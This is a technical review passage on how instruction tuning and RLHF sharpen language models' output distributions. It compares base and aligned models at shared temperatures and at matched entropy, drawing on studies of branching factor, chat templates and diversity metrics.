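Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had already measured such a gap in Llama-2-7B. He had the base and chat versions each complete the prompt "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times at $T = 1$, and computed the entropy over the five most likely tokens at each step. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model, which he called "hot", and 0.96 bits for the chat model, which he called "cold". These averages correspond to about 2.8 and 1.9 effective tokens. The ratio of 1.4 is lower than in later measurements,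 partly because he counted only five tokens, and perhaps also because he left out the chat template, the markup that normally surrounds a user's message.

Much of the sharpening happens before any preference tuning. In one openly released series of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on the story task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two preference-tuning methods each lowered it only a little further, to 2.17. The formula for the RLHF optimum in the previous section covers only the preference-tuning step. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, fine-tuning also had the larger effect, cutting the branching factor by 42%, compared with 21% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a cut of 26% compared with 15% for fine-tuning. *The Alignment Tax*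 (2026) reports that token entropy dropped 34% with DPO in the Zephyr series.

### How entropy changes along the output

Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor for every five tokens of output and found that it usually declines as the text gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It declines even when the prompt is a random string. To see why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again. They concluded that a model's predictions narrow as the context includes more of its own text, and that alignment lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

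Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the opposite trend in base models. They gave models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and had them write up to 1,024 more. The entropy per token rose as the generated text got longer. In human-written text, a model's average surprise at each successive token stays about constant or falls slightly.

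Different sampling settings probably explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues sampled at $T = 1$ from the full distribution, whereas Yang and colleagues cut off the tail with top-p 0.9. An unlikely token from the tail can make the rest of the text harder to predict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a small experiment with the base model Llama-3.1-70B in which entropy stayed roughly flat along the output at $T = 1$, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

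Temperature changes the odds at each draw, and the tokens drawn then change the distributions at later steps. Halving a base model's temperature therefore lowers its entropy by more than rescaling its $T = 1$ distributions would suggest, because text sampled at a lower temperature is itself more predictable.

### Sensitivity to the sampling settings

If an aligned model has few plausible tokens at each step, changing the sampler should affect it less. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy at the mildest and the most random of their four settings.

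| Model | $T = 0.6$, top-p 0.9 | $T = 1$, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues report that accuracy typically drops by under 10% for aligned models and by up to 31% for base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a clear exception. It lost about as large a share of its accuracy as the 70-billion-parameter base model, so alignment alone doesn't make a model insensitive to temperature.

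When both 70-billion-parameter models are sampled at $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.9, the aligned model leads by half a percentage point. When both are sampled at $T = 1$ without truncation, it leads by more than 12 points. The choice of shared setting can therefore determine whether alignment appears to have done nothing for accuracy on these questions or to have helped a great deal.

The measured difference in sharpness also nearly disappears at the cooler setting. On the same questions, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 1.28 for its aligned version, and 1.35 and 1.31 for the smaller pair. Temperature is only part of the reason, because worked examples and step-by-step reasoning leave even a base model with little choice about most tokens. Small gaps still add up over a long output. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 gives about 100 times as many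 effective outputs as one of 1.28. The accuracy of single answers also still varied much more for the large base model, with a standard deviation of 27.8 compared with 16.4 for the aligned one.

### The effect of an aligned-style opening

The gap is widest at the start of an answer, so a few opening words might account for much of it. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. When the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. On ordinary user requests, most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. On MMLU it dropped more slowly, but still substantially.

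Yang and colleagues conclude that base models already contain low-entropy ways of answering, and that alignment mainly steers models toward them through stylistic words such as "Sure". The benefit of forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to open with "Alright", described in the previous section, fits this account. If the account is right, an aligned model's sharpness at its hundredth token comes partly from the text it has already written, and a base model continuing the same text would also be sharp there without any change of temperature.

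The experiment is weaker evidence for the role of style than it first appears. The small model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, so some of the drop may come from settling those choices, whatever the style of the words. Any sensible continuation might have had a similar effect.

### Exact distributions over a single answer

Branching factors average over many tokens and rely on sampled text. A question with a short, closed list of answers allows a more exact measurement. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and calculated the probability of every possible answer. For each integer $n$, he summed over its usual spellings, with and without a leading space:

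$$P(n) = \sum_{v} \left[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\right] P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v).$$

The product is the probability of writing the tokens $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ that spell the number. The last factor is the probability of stopping there. Without it, an answer of 17 would also count towards 1. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over the valid integers. The method needs no samples, so it has no sampling error.

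Ansari compared 15 base models, none larger than eight billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. The table shows the effective number of answers, calculated from his entropies for $N = 30$ at $T = 1$. A perfectly even choice would give 30.

| Model pair | Effective answers, base | Effective answers, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
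|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 1.2 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |

The reduction ranges from a factor of 1.2 for SmolLM2 to 28 for Gemma 3, which gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996. Some of the difference could come from the prompt format, because the prompts for the base models contained two worked examples, while those for the tuned models used a chat template with "Answer: " already in place.

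Top-p does not explain the concentration. Ansari measured distance from uniform as the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. Instruction tuning increased this distance by 0.115 to 0.831. Adding top-p 0.95 at $T = 1$ increased it by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082.

At lower temperatures the sampler can matter more. For Qwen3-0.6B at $T = 0.7$, top-p 0.95 raised the probability of the most likely number from 0.58 to 0.80 on one computer and to 0.68 on another. The two computers' distributions were almost the same before truncation, but tiny rounding differences near the cutoff left 5 possible numbers on the first and 11 on the second.

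The exact distributions also allow a test of whether tuning only rescales the logits. The favourite number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs, which is evidence against one uniform rescaling. It is not proof, because the prompts differed and some tokenizers may split a number into several tokens. When a number is split, token-level temperature can change which complete answer is most likely, as the previous section showed.

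The kinds of number that the tuned models avoid are more informative. With $N = 100$, base models chose 1 about 0.36 times as often as a typical number in the interior of the range, and tuned models chose it less than 0.0001 times as often. Sharpening could do this, if it multiplied the logits by about nine. But base models gave the round numbers 10, 20 and so on up to 90 about 92% of their fair share, and the same sharpening would leave them with roughly half of it. The tuned models gave them almost nothing. Instruction tuning seems to have exaggerated one existing habit and added a new one. (These figures are medians over different models, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

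### Instruction tuning beside a lower temperature

Cao and colleagues compared the two operations by measuring the entropy of the text a model generates and the model's log loss on human text, which is the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens people wrote. A model with low log loss gives reasonable probability to the whole range of things people write, so they treat a rise in log loss as a loss of diversity. A model is entropy-calibrated when its entropy and log loss are equal. Base models at $T = 1$ had more entropy than log loss, so their text was more random than their predictions of human text would justify.

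Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 reduced entropy and raised log loss. Instruction tuning usually had the same two effects, so by these measures it resembles lowering the temperature.

The size of the effect varies between models, however. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, roughly the same temperature calibrated base models of every size. The effect of instruction tuning grew with model size, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Even within this family, therefore, no single temperature change matches the effect of instruction tuning. The trend with size did not hold across families, and in Llama 3 instruction tuning appeared to make calibration worse. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration, so the Llama 3 result deserves little weight.

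Two older results differ on whether a single temperature could undo the sharpening. In the calibration experiment from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), described in the previous section, a single temperature largely undid it. But the tasks were multiple-choice, so only one position in the text mattered.

A year later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined whole responses in *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's model family. They sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and used Self-BLEU to measure how much the wording overlapped. For creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, a higher temperature continued to add variety after successive rounds of RLHF. For factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, it added less and less. RLHF therefore sharpened the model more on factual prompts than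 on creative ones.

Mohammadi had the Llama-2 chat model complete the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, and the outputs formed four distinct clusters. When he changed a sentence partway through, the model drifted back to one of its usual versions. He saw this in the chat model at $T = 1$ but not in the base model at low temperatures. The observation comes from a single prompt, but it is what one would expect if alignment had changed the course of a whole text as well as the probabilities at each step.

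### Chat templates and a model's own text

A chat template labels each stretch of text as coming from the user or the assistant. Yang and colleagues used templates only with the aligned models, since base models don't need them. The ratios they measured therefore combine the effects of training and the template.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the chat template by running five instruction-tuned models with and without it, at $T = 1$ and top-p 0.9 in both cases. The template lowered token entropy, especially early in the output. It also lowered the diversity of complete responses in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For example, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average embedding distance between its completions was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without. Even plain-text labels for the user and the assistant reduced diversity.

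Two other studies found an effect in the same direction. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), instruction-tuned models scored lower on both diversity and quality with a conversation template than with a plain completion prompt. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes how fourteen models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the models used templates, but without templates they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

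At the same temperature, the same model can look quite diverse or quite repetitive depending on whether the prompt uses the chat template. Omitting the template better matches the base model's conditions, while including it better reflects how people use the aligned model. Either choice is valid, but omitting the template will usually make alignment appear to reduce diversity less.

An aligned model's entropy also depends on who wrote the text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, G. and Lindsey report a median token entropy of 0.02 nats (1.02 effective tokens) on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats (5.7 effective tokens) on ordinary web text without a template. These two cases differ in more than authorship, so they also had the model read answers that it and four other instruction-tuned models had written to the same 20 prompts. They presented each answer as the assistant's words, as the user's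 words or without a template. Entropy was lower on the model's own answers in every format, and lowest when they appeared as the assistant's. The corresponding base model's entropy was almost the same across authors and varied only modestly across formats.

This extra confidence on a model's own text was absent in models of about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the other formats, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers increased it.

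These results make implicit temperature harder to measure. Comparing the entropies of the base and aligned models on the same human-written passages holds the text constant, but it would underestimate how sharp aligned models are in use, because they are less sharp on such text than on their own answers. Measuring each model on its own output avoids that error, but the distributions being compared then follow different texts.

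### When one temperature has to cover every position

With reductions as large as those Yang and colleagues measured, the temperature an aligned model needs to match its base model can differ considerably between steps. Suppose that 20 tokens are plausible at some step, and that an aligned model gives one of them a probability of 0.976 and divides the rest equally among the others, for a branching factor of 1.2. If this is the first step in the output and the base model's branching factor there is 12, the aligned model needs a temperature of about 2.7 to match it. If the step comes later and the base model's branching factor is only 2.4, a temperature of about 1.4 is enough.

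As in the earlier example with two positions, a temperature between the two values fits neither step. Most tokens in a long output come after the opening, so a temperature chosen to match average entropy will be closer to the lower value. The aligned model's average entropy then matches the base model's, but it still begins nearly every answer the same way. Because the opening often determines the topic or approach, the aligned model's complete outputs may remain much more alike than the base model's.

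Differences between prompts cause the same problem. A temperature fitted on a mixture of factual questions and story requests may be too low to vary the factual answers, which is usually harmless, and too high for the stories. A temperature fitted without a chat template will be too low when the template is used. An estimate of implicit temperature is therefore specific to the prompts, the template, the output length and the text on which the researcher measured entropy.

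## Comparisons at the same temperature

Researchers usually compare models at the same temperature. This requires only the models' outputs, so it works even through a commercial interface that hides the token probabilities. It also prevents researchers from steering the result by choosing a separate temperature for each model.

A comparison at the same temperature measures how much variety a user loses by switching models without changing the settings. Many users of chat products can't change the temperature, so this is the loss that matters to them. But the result holds only for the chosen temperature, which may suit one model but not the other. The comparison also doesn't show whether a user could recover the lost variety by raising the temperature.

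### An early result at T = 1

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at $T = 1$ and measured lexical diversity (a count of distinct word sequences, corrected for length), embedding distance, and a score from a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which judges whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On summaries of Reddit posts, the RLHF model had much lower lexical diversity and embedding distance, while the NLI scores barely differed.

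In initial experiments on instruction following, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect this is because of their metrics, which suit outputs of about a sentence. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

At $T = 1$ the measured loss of variety includes all the sharpening that RLHF caused, and one temperature is not enough to tell how much of the loss that sharpening explains. Kirk and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned model, so their result leaves out any variety lost during fine-tuning, which caused much of the sharpening in several of the model families described above.

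They also found that a heavier KL penalty lowered both performance and the diversity of outputs for a single input, even though it should hold the RLHF model closer to its starting point and so preserve more of its variety. The formula for the RLHF optimum is therefore a poor guide to how much variety a trained model keeps.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints at T = 0.6

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with a pretrained base model. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested values. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each checkpoint at $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.95.

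The checkpoints form three lineages. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models. The Instruct models start from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and learn from a broader mix of direct answers. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the results concern final answers.

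Average embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to about 1.8. The table shows how much each stage changed embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
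| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, as well as the training method, determine where diversity is lost. Sampling the models at the same temperature makes this harder to establish. Fine-tuning on the Instruct data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think checkpoint had lost. The model may have learned more kinds of answer from the broader data, or the data may only have flattened its next-token distributions. Embedding distance at a single temperature would rise in either case.

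One pattern does suggest that post-training did more than sharpen the model. On WritingPrompts, a set of story requests, embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, but the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Lowering the base model's temperature would normally reduce both. The Think model seems to have many ways of wording a small range of stories, as the ten paraphrases in the first section did. (On grade-school maths problems, both scores fell, so the pattern isn't universal.)

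### What the temperature check rules out

Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model again at the settings its developers recommend, $T = 1.0$ and top-p 0.7. Average embedding distance was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the shared setting. The shared setting had therefore understated both the base model's diversity in recommended use and the loss after alignment. Measured from 0.368, the loss is 68% rather than 64% for the final Think model and 71% rather than 67% for the final Instruct model.

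On 14 of the 15 tasks, the base model was more diverse at its recommended settings than at the shared one. The exception was CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarise, where its embedding distance was 0.254 at the recommended settings and 0.279 at the shared one. On that task, comparing the models at the shared setting slightly exaggerates the aligned model's loss of diversity.

A hotter model can have less variety here because the check changed top-p as well as temperature, and the two changes work against each other. In the four-colour example, the base model has 1.98 effective tokens at $T = 1$ with top-p 0.7, because top-p keeps only blue and green. At $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.95, red is kept too, and the model has 2.72 effective tokens. The 0.045 difference is the net effect of both changes, so it doesn't measure the base model's sensitivity to temperature alone.

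The result answers one objection to the study, that the base model looked diverse only because it ran at an unsuitable temperature. At the developers' settings, the average gap is wider. But Karouzos and colleagues never raised the temperature of the aligned models, so they can't tell how much of the lost diversity a user could recover that way. They nevertheless state in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone".

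They did test one inference-time change, which was to make the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task. That is a fair description on average across most tasks, but not of their summarisation scores. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220.

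The extra variety came with much worse summaries. With reasoning, a judge model chose the Think model's summaries over the reference summaries 38% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on CNN/DailyMail. Without reasoning, those rates fell to 13% and 50%. Removing reasoning is a poor way to restore diversity, but it shows that an aligned model's score can change a great deal with no further training.

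### Changing the temperature of the aligned model only

*The Alignment Tax* varies the sampling settings only for an aligned model and keeps the base model at $T = 1$. Its main comparison used Qwen3-14B and its instruction-tuned version on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It grouped ten answers per question into clusters by the overlap of their two-character sequences. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters and the aligned model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one.

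These figures depend heavily on a limit of 40 tokens per answer. In a test on 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the aligned model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30 and reduced the share of questions with a single cluster from 32% to 8%. A difference remained, because the base model almost never gave a single cluster at any length. But much of the aligned model's apparent collapse at $T = 1$ came from similar wording at the start of its answers.

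Clustering answers by wording can also miss similarities between them. On the full set of 790 questions, the aligned model's answers formed a single cluster on 40% of questions when grouped by wording and on 79% when grouped by embedding similarity. The 79% figure may be unreliable. In a check with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 50 questions, two embedding models both often put all the answers to a question in one cluster, but the correlation between their cluster counts for individual questions was only 0.03.

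The loss varied widely between model families under the same settings. Zephyr, an aligned version of Mistral-7B, averaged 8.01 clusters, compared with 9.28 for its base model. Tulu 3, an aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 9.31, compared with 9.46. Ten samples can form at most ten clusters, so base models that average more than nine are close to the maximum, and the measure may be missing differences between them and their aligned versions.

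*The Alignment Tax* argues that alternative sampling settings can't undo the loss of variety. On 200 questions, it compares plain sampling at $T = 1$ with top-p 0.9, top-p 0.95 and $T = 0.7$. All three alternatives make the model less random, so there was little reason to expect more variety from any of them. At $T = 0.7$, for example, the average number of clusters fell from 3.58 to 2.96. Only a 50-question test went above $T = 1$, and it did not include the base model.

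### Two shared temperatures, two answers

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied several preference-tuning methods to a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model. They drew 16 responses per prompt from every model in the study at both $T = 0.1$ and $T = 1.0$. As in the study by Kirk and colleagues, the baseline was the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one.

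At $T = 0.1$, the differences in embedding distance nearly vanished. On AlpacaEval, a collection of user instructions, the fine-tuned and DPO models both scored 0.090. At $T = 1.0$, the fine-tuned model scored 0.288 and the DPO model 0.261. The gap in the four-colour example also closed near $T = 0$.

The choice of temperature reversed the result for one method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference tuning that needs only answers marked as good or bad, not pairs of answers. The diversity score in the table is the average of embedding distance, an NLI score and a lexical score.

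| Test set | Fine-tuned, $T = 0.1$ | KTO, $T = 0.1$ | Fine-tuned, $T = 1.0$ | KTO, $T = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 0.135 | 0.162 | 0.469 | 0.459 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 0.173 | 0.195 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Multi-step instructions | 0.204 | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.496 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.391 | 0.408 |

At $T = 0.1$, KTO appears to increase diversity on all four test sets. At $T = 1.0$, it appears to reduce diversity on three of them, although the difference on multi-step instructions is negligible. A researcher who tested only one of these temperatures would not have seen that the other led to a different conclusion.

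Response length may explain the reversal. At $T = 0.1$, two responses diverge only where two tokens are nearly equal in probability. A longer response has more such places, and Janiak and colleagues found the KTO model less concise than the fine-tuned one. At $T = 1.0$, even short responses have many chances to diverge, and the sharpness of the distributions matters more.

Temperature affected embedding distance much more than training method did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the fine-tuned model's embedding distance on AlpacaFarm from 0.069 to 0.258, almost a factor of four. At a fixed temperature, preference tuning changed embedding distance by no more than about a third on any test set. Janiak and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on diversity.

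That is plausible for preference tuning of this model, but a model that has already been fine-tuned is an easy baseline to match. Fine-tuning caused the largest drop in the Olmo 3 lineages, and the LLaMA results don't show whether a higher temperature would reverse a loss of that size.

### When a base model's mistakes count as diversity

Wrong answers usually differ from the right one and often from one another, so a model that makes more mistakes can score higher on diversity without offering more good answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this on six tasks where a program can check the output. They computed embedding distance over all 16 outputs, then over the correct ones alone, for prompts with at least two correct outputs.

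The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of the loss that remains when only correct outputs count.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
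| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, almost all of the loss of diversity is a narrowing among acceptable outputs, whereas on HumanEval nine tenths of the loss disappears when failed programs are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues report broadly similar shares in their text for most tasks, but only 38% for MBPP. That figure is hard to reconcile with their scores for either final model.

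The HumanEval result deserves the least weight. The paper gives the base model's accuracy on it as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. The score for correct outputs is also biased, especially when accuracy is low, because it covers only problems the model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. Those are probably the easiest problems, where correct programs have the least room to differ, so the base model's correct outputs may be more varied than its score of 0.123 suggests.

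A shared temperature affects how many mistakes enter the comparison. Even at $T = 0.6$, the base model got nearly half of the GSM8K answers wrong, while the final Think model got 7% wrong. Making sampling more random tends to widen such a gap, as it did in the accuracy tests by Yang and colleagues. At $T = 1$, more of the base model's extra variety is therefore likely to consist of mistakes. At even higher temperatures, unlikely tokens can raise the base model's diversity score just by making its text incoherent.

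Stories and opinions have no answer key, so this split isn't possible for the tasks where people most want variety. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the base model's high score on WritingPrompts may therefore come from stories that wander or become incoherent, but embedding distance can't distinguish these from original stories.

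A majority vote can filter out scattered mistakes. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model had little to gain, since its accuracy was already 93%. With 16 attempts, both models solved about 95% of the problems at least once. The base model's variety on this task therefore reflected unreliable use of an existing ability more than a wider range of solutions.

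### When a low temperature makes a base model repeat itself

A low shared temperature can cause the opposite error. Base models at low temperatures often fall into loops, where each repetition makes the next one more likely. If the base model's output is repetitive for this reason, a comparison with the aligned model may show little or no loss of diversity.

An informal replication, from early 2023, of a 2022 forum post gives a small example. The post described "mode collapse" in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, meaning that the model kept returning to the same outputs with high confidence, and linked this to RLHF. Part of its evidence was that the model tended to end a story about the engineer Blake Lemoine and machine rights with a character leaving.

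The replication gave the same opening to davinci, an older GPT-3 model without this further training, at $T = 0.3$. Six of its ten continuations also had a character leave, and three got stuck repeating the same few sentences. At that temperature, a base model just as readily produced an ending that had looked like a symptom of alignment training. Ten samples from one prompt can't show how common this is, and no one compared the two models over a range of temperatures.

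OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, not trained it with RLHF. The RLHF model was its successor, text-davinci-003. Both had started from code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong base model for either. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Four random-number prompts showed no consistent order of entropy among these two models and code-davinci-002. The original observations were therefore evidence about supervised fine-tuning and did not support the claim that RLHF causes collapse.

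Repetition may also have affected the Olmo 3 comparison. When Karouzos and colleagues moved the base model from its recommended settings to $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.95, its lexical score fell by 34 to 37% on the story requests, the contested questions and WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. These three tasks had the longest outputs, averaging roughly 700 to 870 words across the models, which is long enough for a model to get stuck repeating itself. On GSM8K, where outputs averaged 137 words, the score rose slightly.

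A lower temperature can reduce lexical variety without causing loops, so the drop only suggests looping. But the drop does affect the size of one result. On the story requests, the final Think model's lexical score was 0.57 higher than the base model's score at the shared setting, but only 0.44 higher than the base model's score at its recommended setting.

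## Comparisons at the same entropy

Comparing base and aligned models at the same entropy removes the difference in randomness that remains when they share a temperature. If alignment training had only multiplied every logit by the same number, the matched models would be identical, and their other scores would differ only by sampling noise. A larger gap after matching is therefore evidence that training did more than rescale the logits.

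### The matching procedure

The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose an entropy, such as average token entropy or the entropy of final answers, and settle the details: the prompts, the maximum length, and whether to calculate it before or after top-p removes tokens.
2. Sample the base model at a chosen temperature and calculate the entropy of its samples.
3. Sample the aligned model on the same prompts at a trial temperature. Raise the temperature if the entropy is too low, lower it if the entropy is too high, and repeat with new samples until the two values agree.
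4. Compare the matched models on a different measure, such as pass@k, human ratings or the number of clusters.

The search in the third step works because, for any fixed set of logits, a higher temperature means more entropy. Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, prove this by differentiating the entropy. Written in terms of the logits $u$, their result is

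$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{P_T}(u)}{T^3},$$

where the variance is over tokens drawn at temperature $T$. It is positive unless all tokens have the same logit, so at most one temperature gives the target entropy.

The proof covers a single next-token distribution. In generated text, the temperature also changes which tokens came earlier, so a search needs new samples at each temperature it tries. The entropy of whole outputs can also fall as the temperature rises. In the earlier example of two openings, one with a single continuation and the other with six, there are 6.4 effective texts at both $T = 0.5$ and about $T = 0.11$, so a search for that value could return either temperature.

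Measuring both models on the same fixed text would take less compute. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) uses this method to follow a model through reinforcement learning. The initial model writes one response to each of 64 prompts, and every later version computes its token entropy on those same responses. Because the text is fixed, any change in entropy must come from the model. The method is less suitable for matching the entropy of two models, because aligned models are less sharp on text they didn't write, so the search for a matching temperature would stop too low.

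The researcher chooses the temperature to make the two entropies agree, so their agreement can't count as a result. They would agree even if alignment had destroyed most of the model's variety. The same is true of the branching factor. The chosen temperature is informative, however, because it estimates the aligned model's implicit temperature on those prompts.

Some developers already use an entropy target to choose sampling temperatures, though for training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) recommends a temperature for reinforcement learning that keeps the temperature-adjusted entropy around 0.3. At $T = 0.6$, this entropy started at about half that value, and the model scored lower than one trained at $T = 0.85$.

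### Origins in the comparison of decoding methods

Researchers first used this design to compare sampling rules on a single model. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked which of temperature, top-k and top-p sampling gives the best text. Each rule has a setting that trades quality against diversity, so a comparison at arbitrary settings would mostly reflect how random each setting made the text. They therefore ran each rule at five settings on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, estimated the entropy of the outputs, and compared human ratings at equal entropy. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations of 30 tokens each.

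Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling produced text of about the same quality over a wide range of entropies, but at low entropy top-p did better than top-k, which did better than temperature. A comparison at one entropy would have shown only part of this, so Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison needs a range of entropy levels. This also applies to base and aligned models, which may be equally good when both are fairly random but differ when both are nearly deterministic.

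They also prove that temperature has a special role in matching if it applies to whole texts. Suppose we want a distribution $Q$ with a certain entropy, lower than the model's own, that stays as close as possible to the model's distribution $P$. The distance to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = -H(Q) - \sum_x Q(x) \log P(x).$$

Because $H(Q)$ is fixed, the closest $Q$ is the one with the highest average $\log P$. Solving with a Lagrange multiplier gives $Q \propto P^{1/\tau}$, which is the sequence-level temperature described above. Ordinary token-level temperature is not guaranteed to give the closest $Q$.

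But being close to the original model did not make the text better. The same researchers built a sampler for this distribution that discarded the most probable texts, because these tend to be repetitive. Raters liked its output less than the output of any token-by-token rule. Two sets of samples from the same model can therefore differ clearly in quality at the same entropy.

Nadeem and colleagues matched the diversity of the outputs instead. They adjusted top-k, top-p and temperature sampling on a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles until the outputs had the same Self-BLEU or the same entropy over short word sequences. The three methods then produced text of similar quality.

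They also tried a stricter matching that resets the temperature at every position so that each next-token distribution has the same entropy. This did far worse than the standard rules, and the text lost basic grammatical structure. A variant that lowered the entropy wherever it was above the target, but never raised it, did as well as the standard rules. The damage therefore came from adding randomness where the context left little doubt about the next token, for example halfway through a person's name.

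Raising the aligned model's temperature to match the base model's entropy damages the text somewhat, because it adds randomness at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Lowering the base model's temperature instead avoids this problem, although at very low temperatures the base model may start to repeat itself. If the two methods lead to different conclusions, the result depends as much on the sampler as on alignment.

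### Raising the temperature after reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied entropy matching to a base model and a version of it post-trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Their main finding is that the trained models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtake them when each model gets tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, for instance, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

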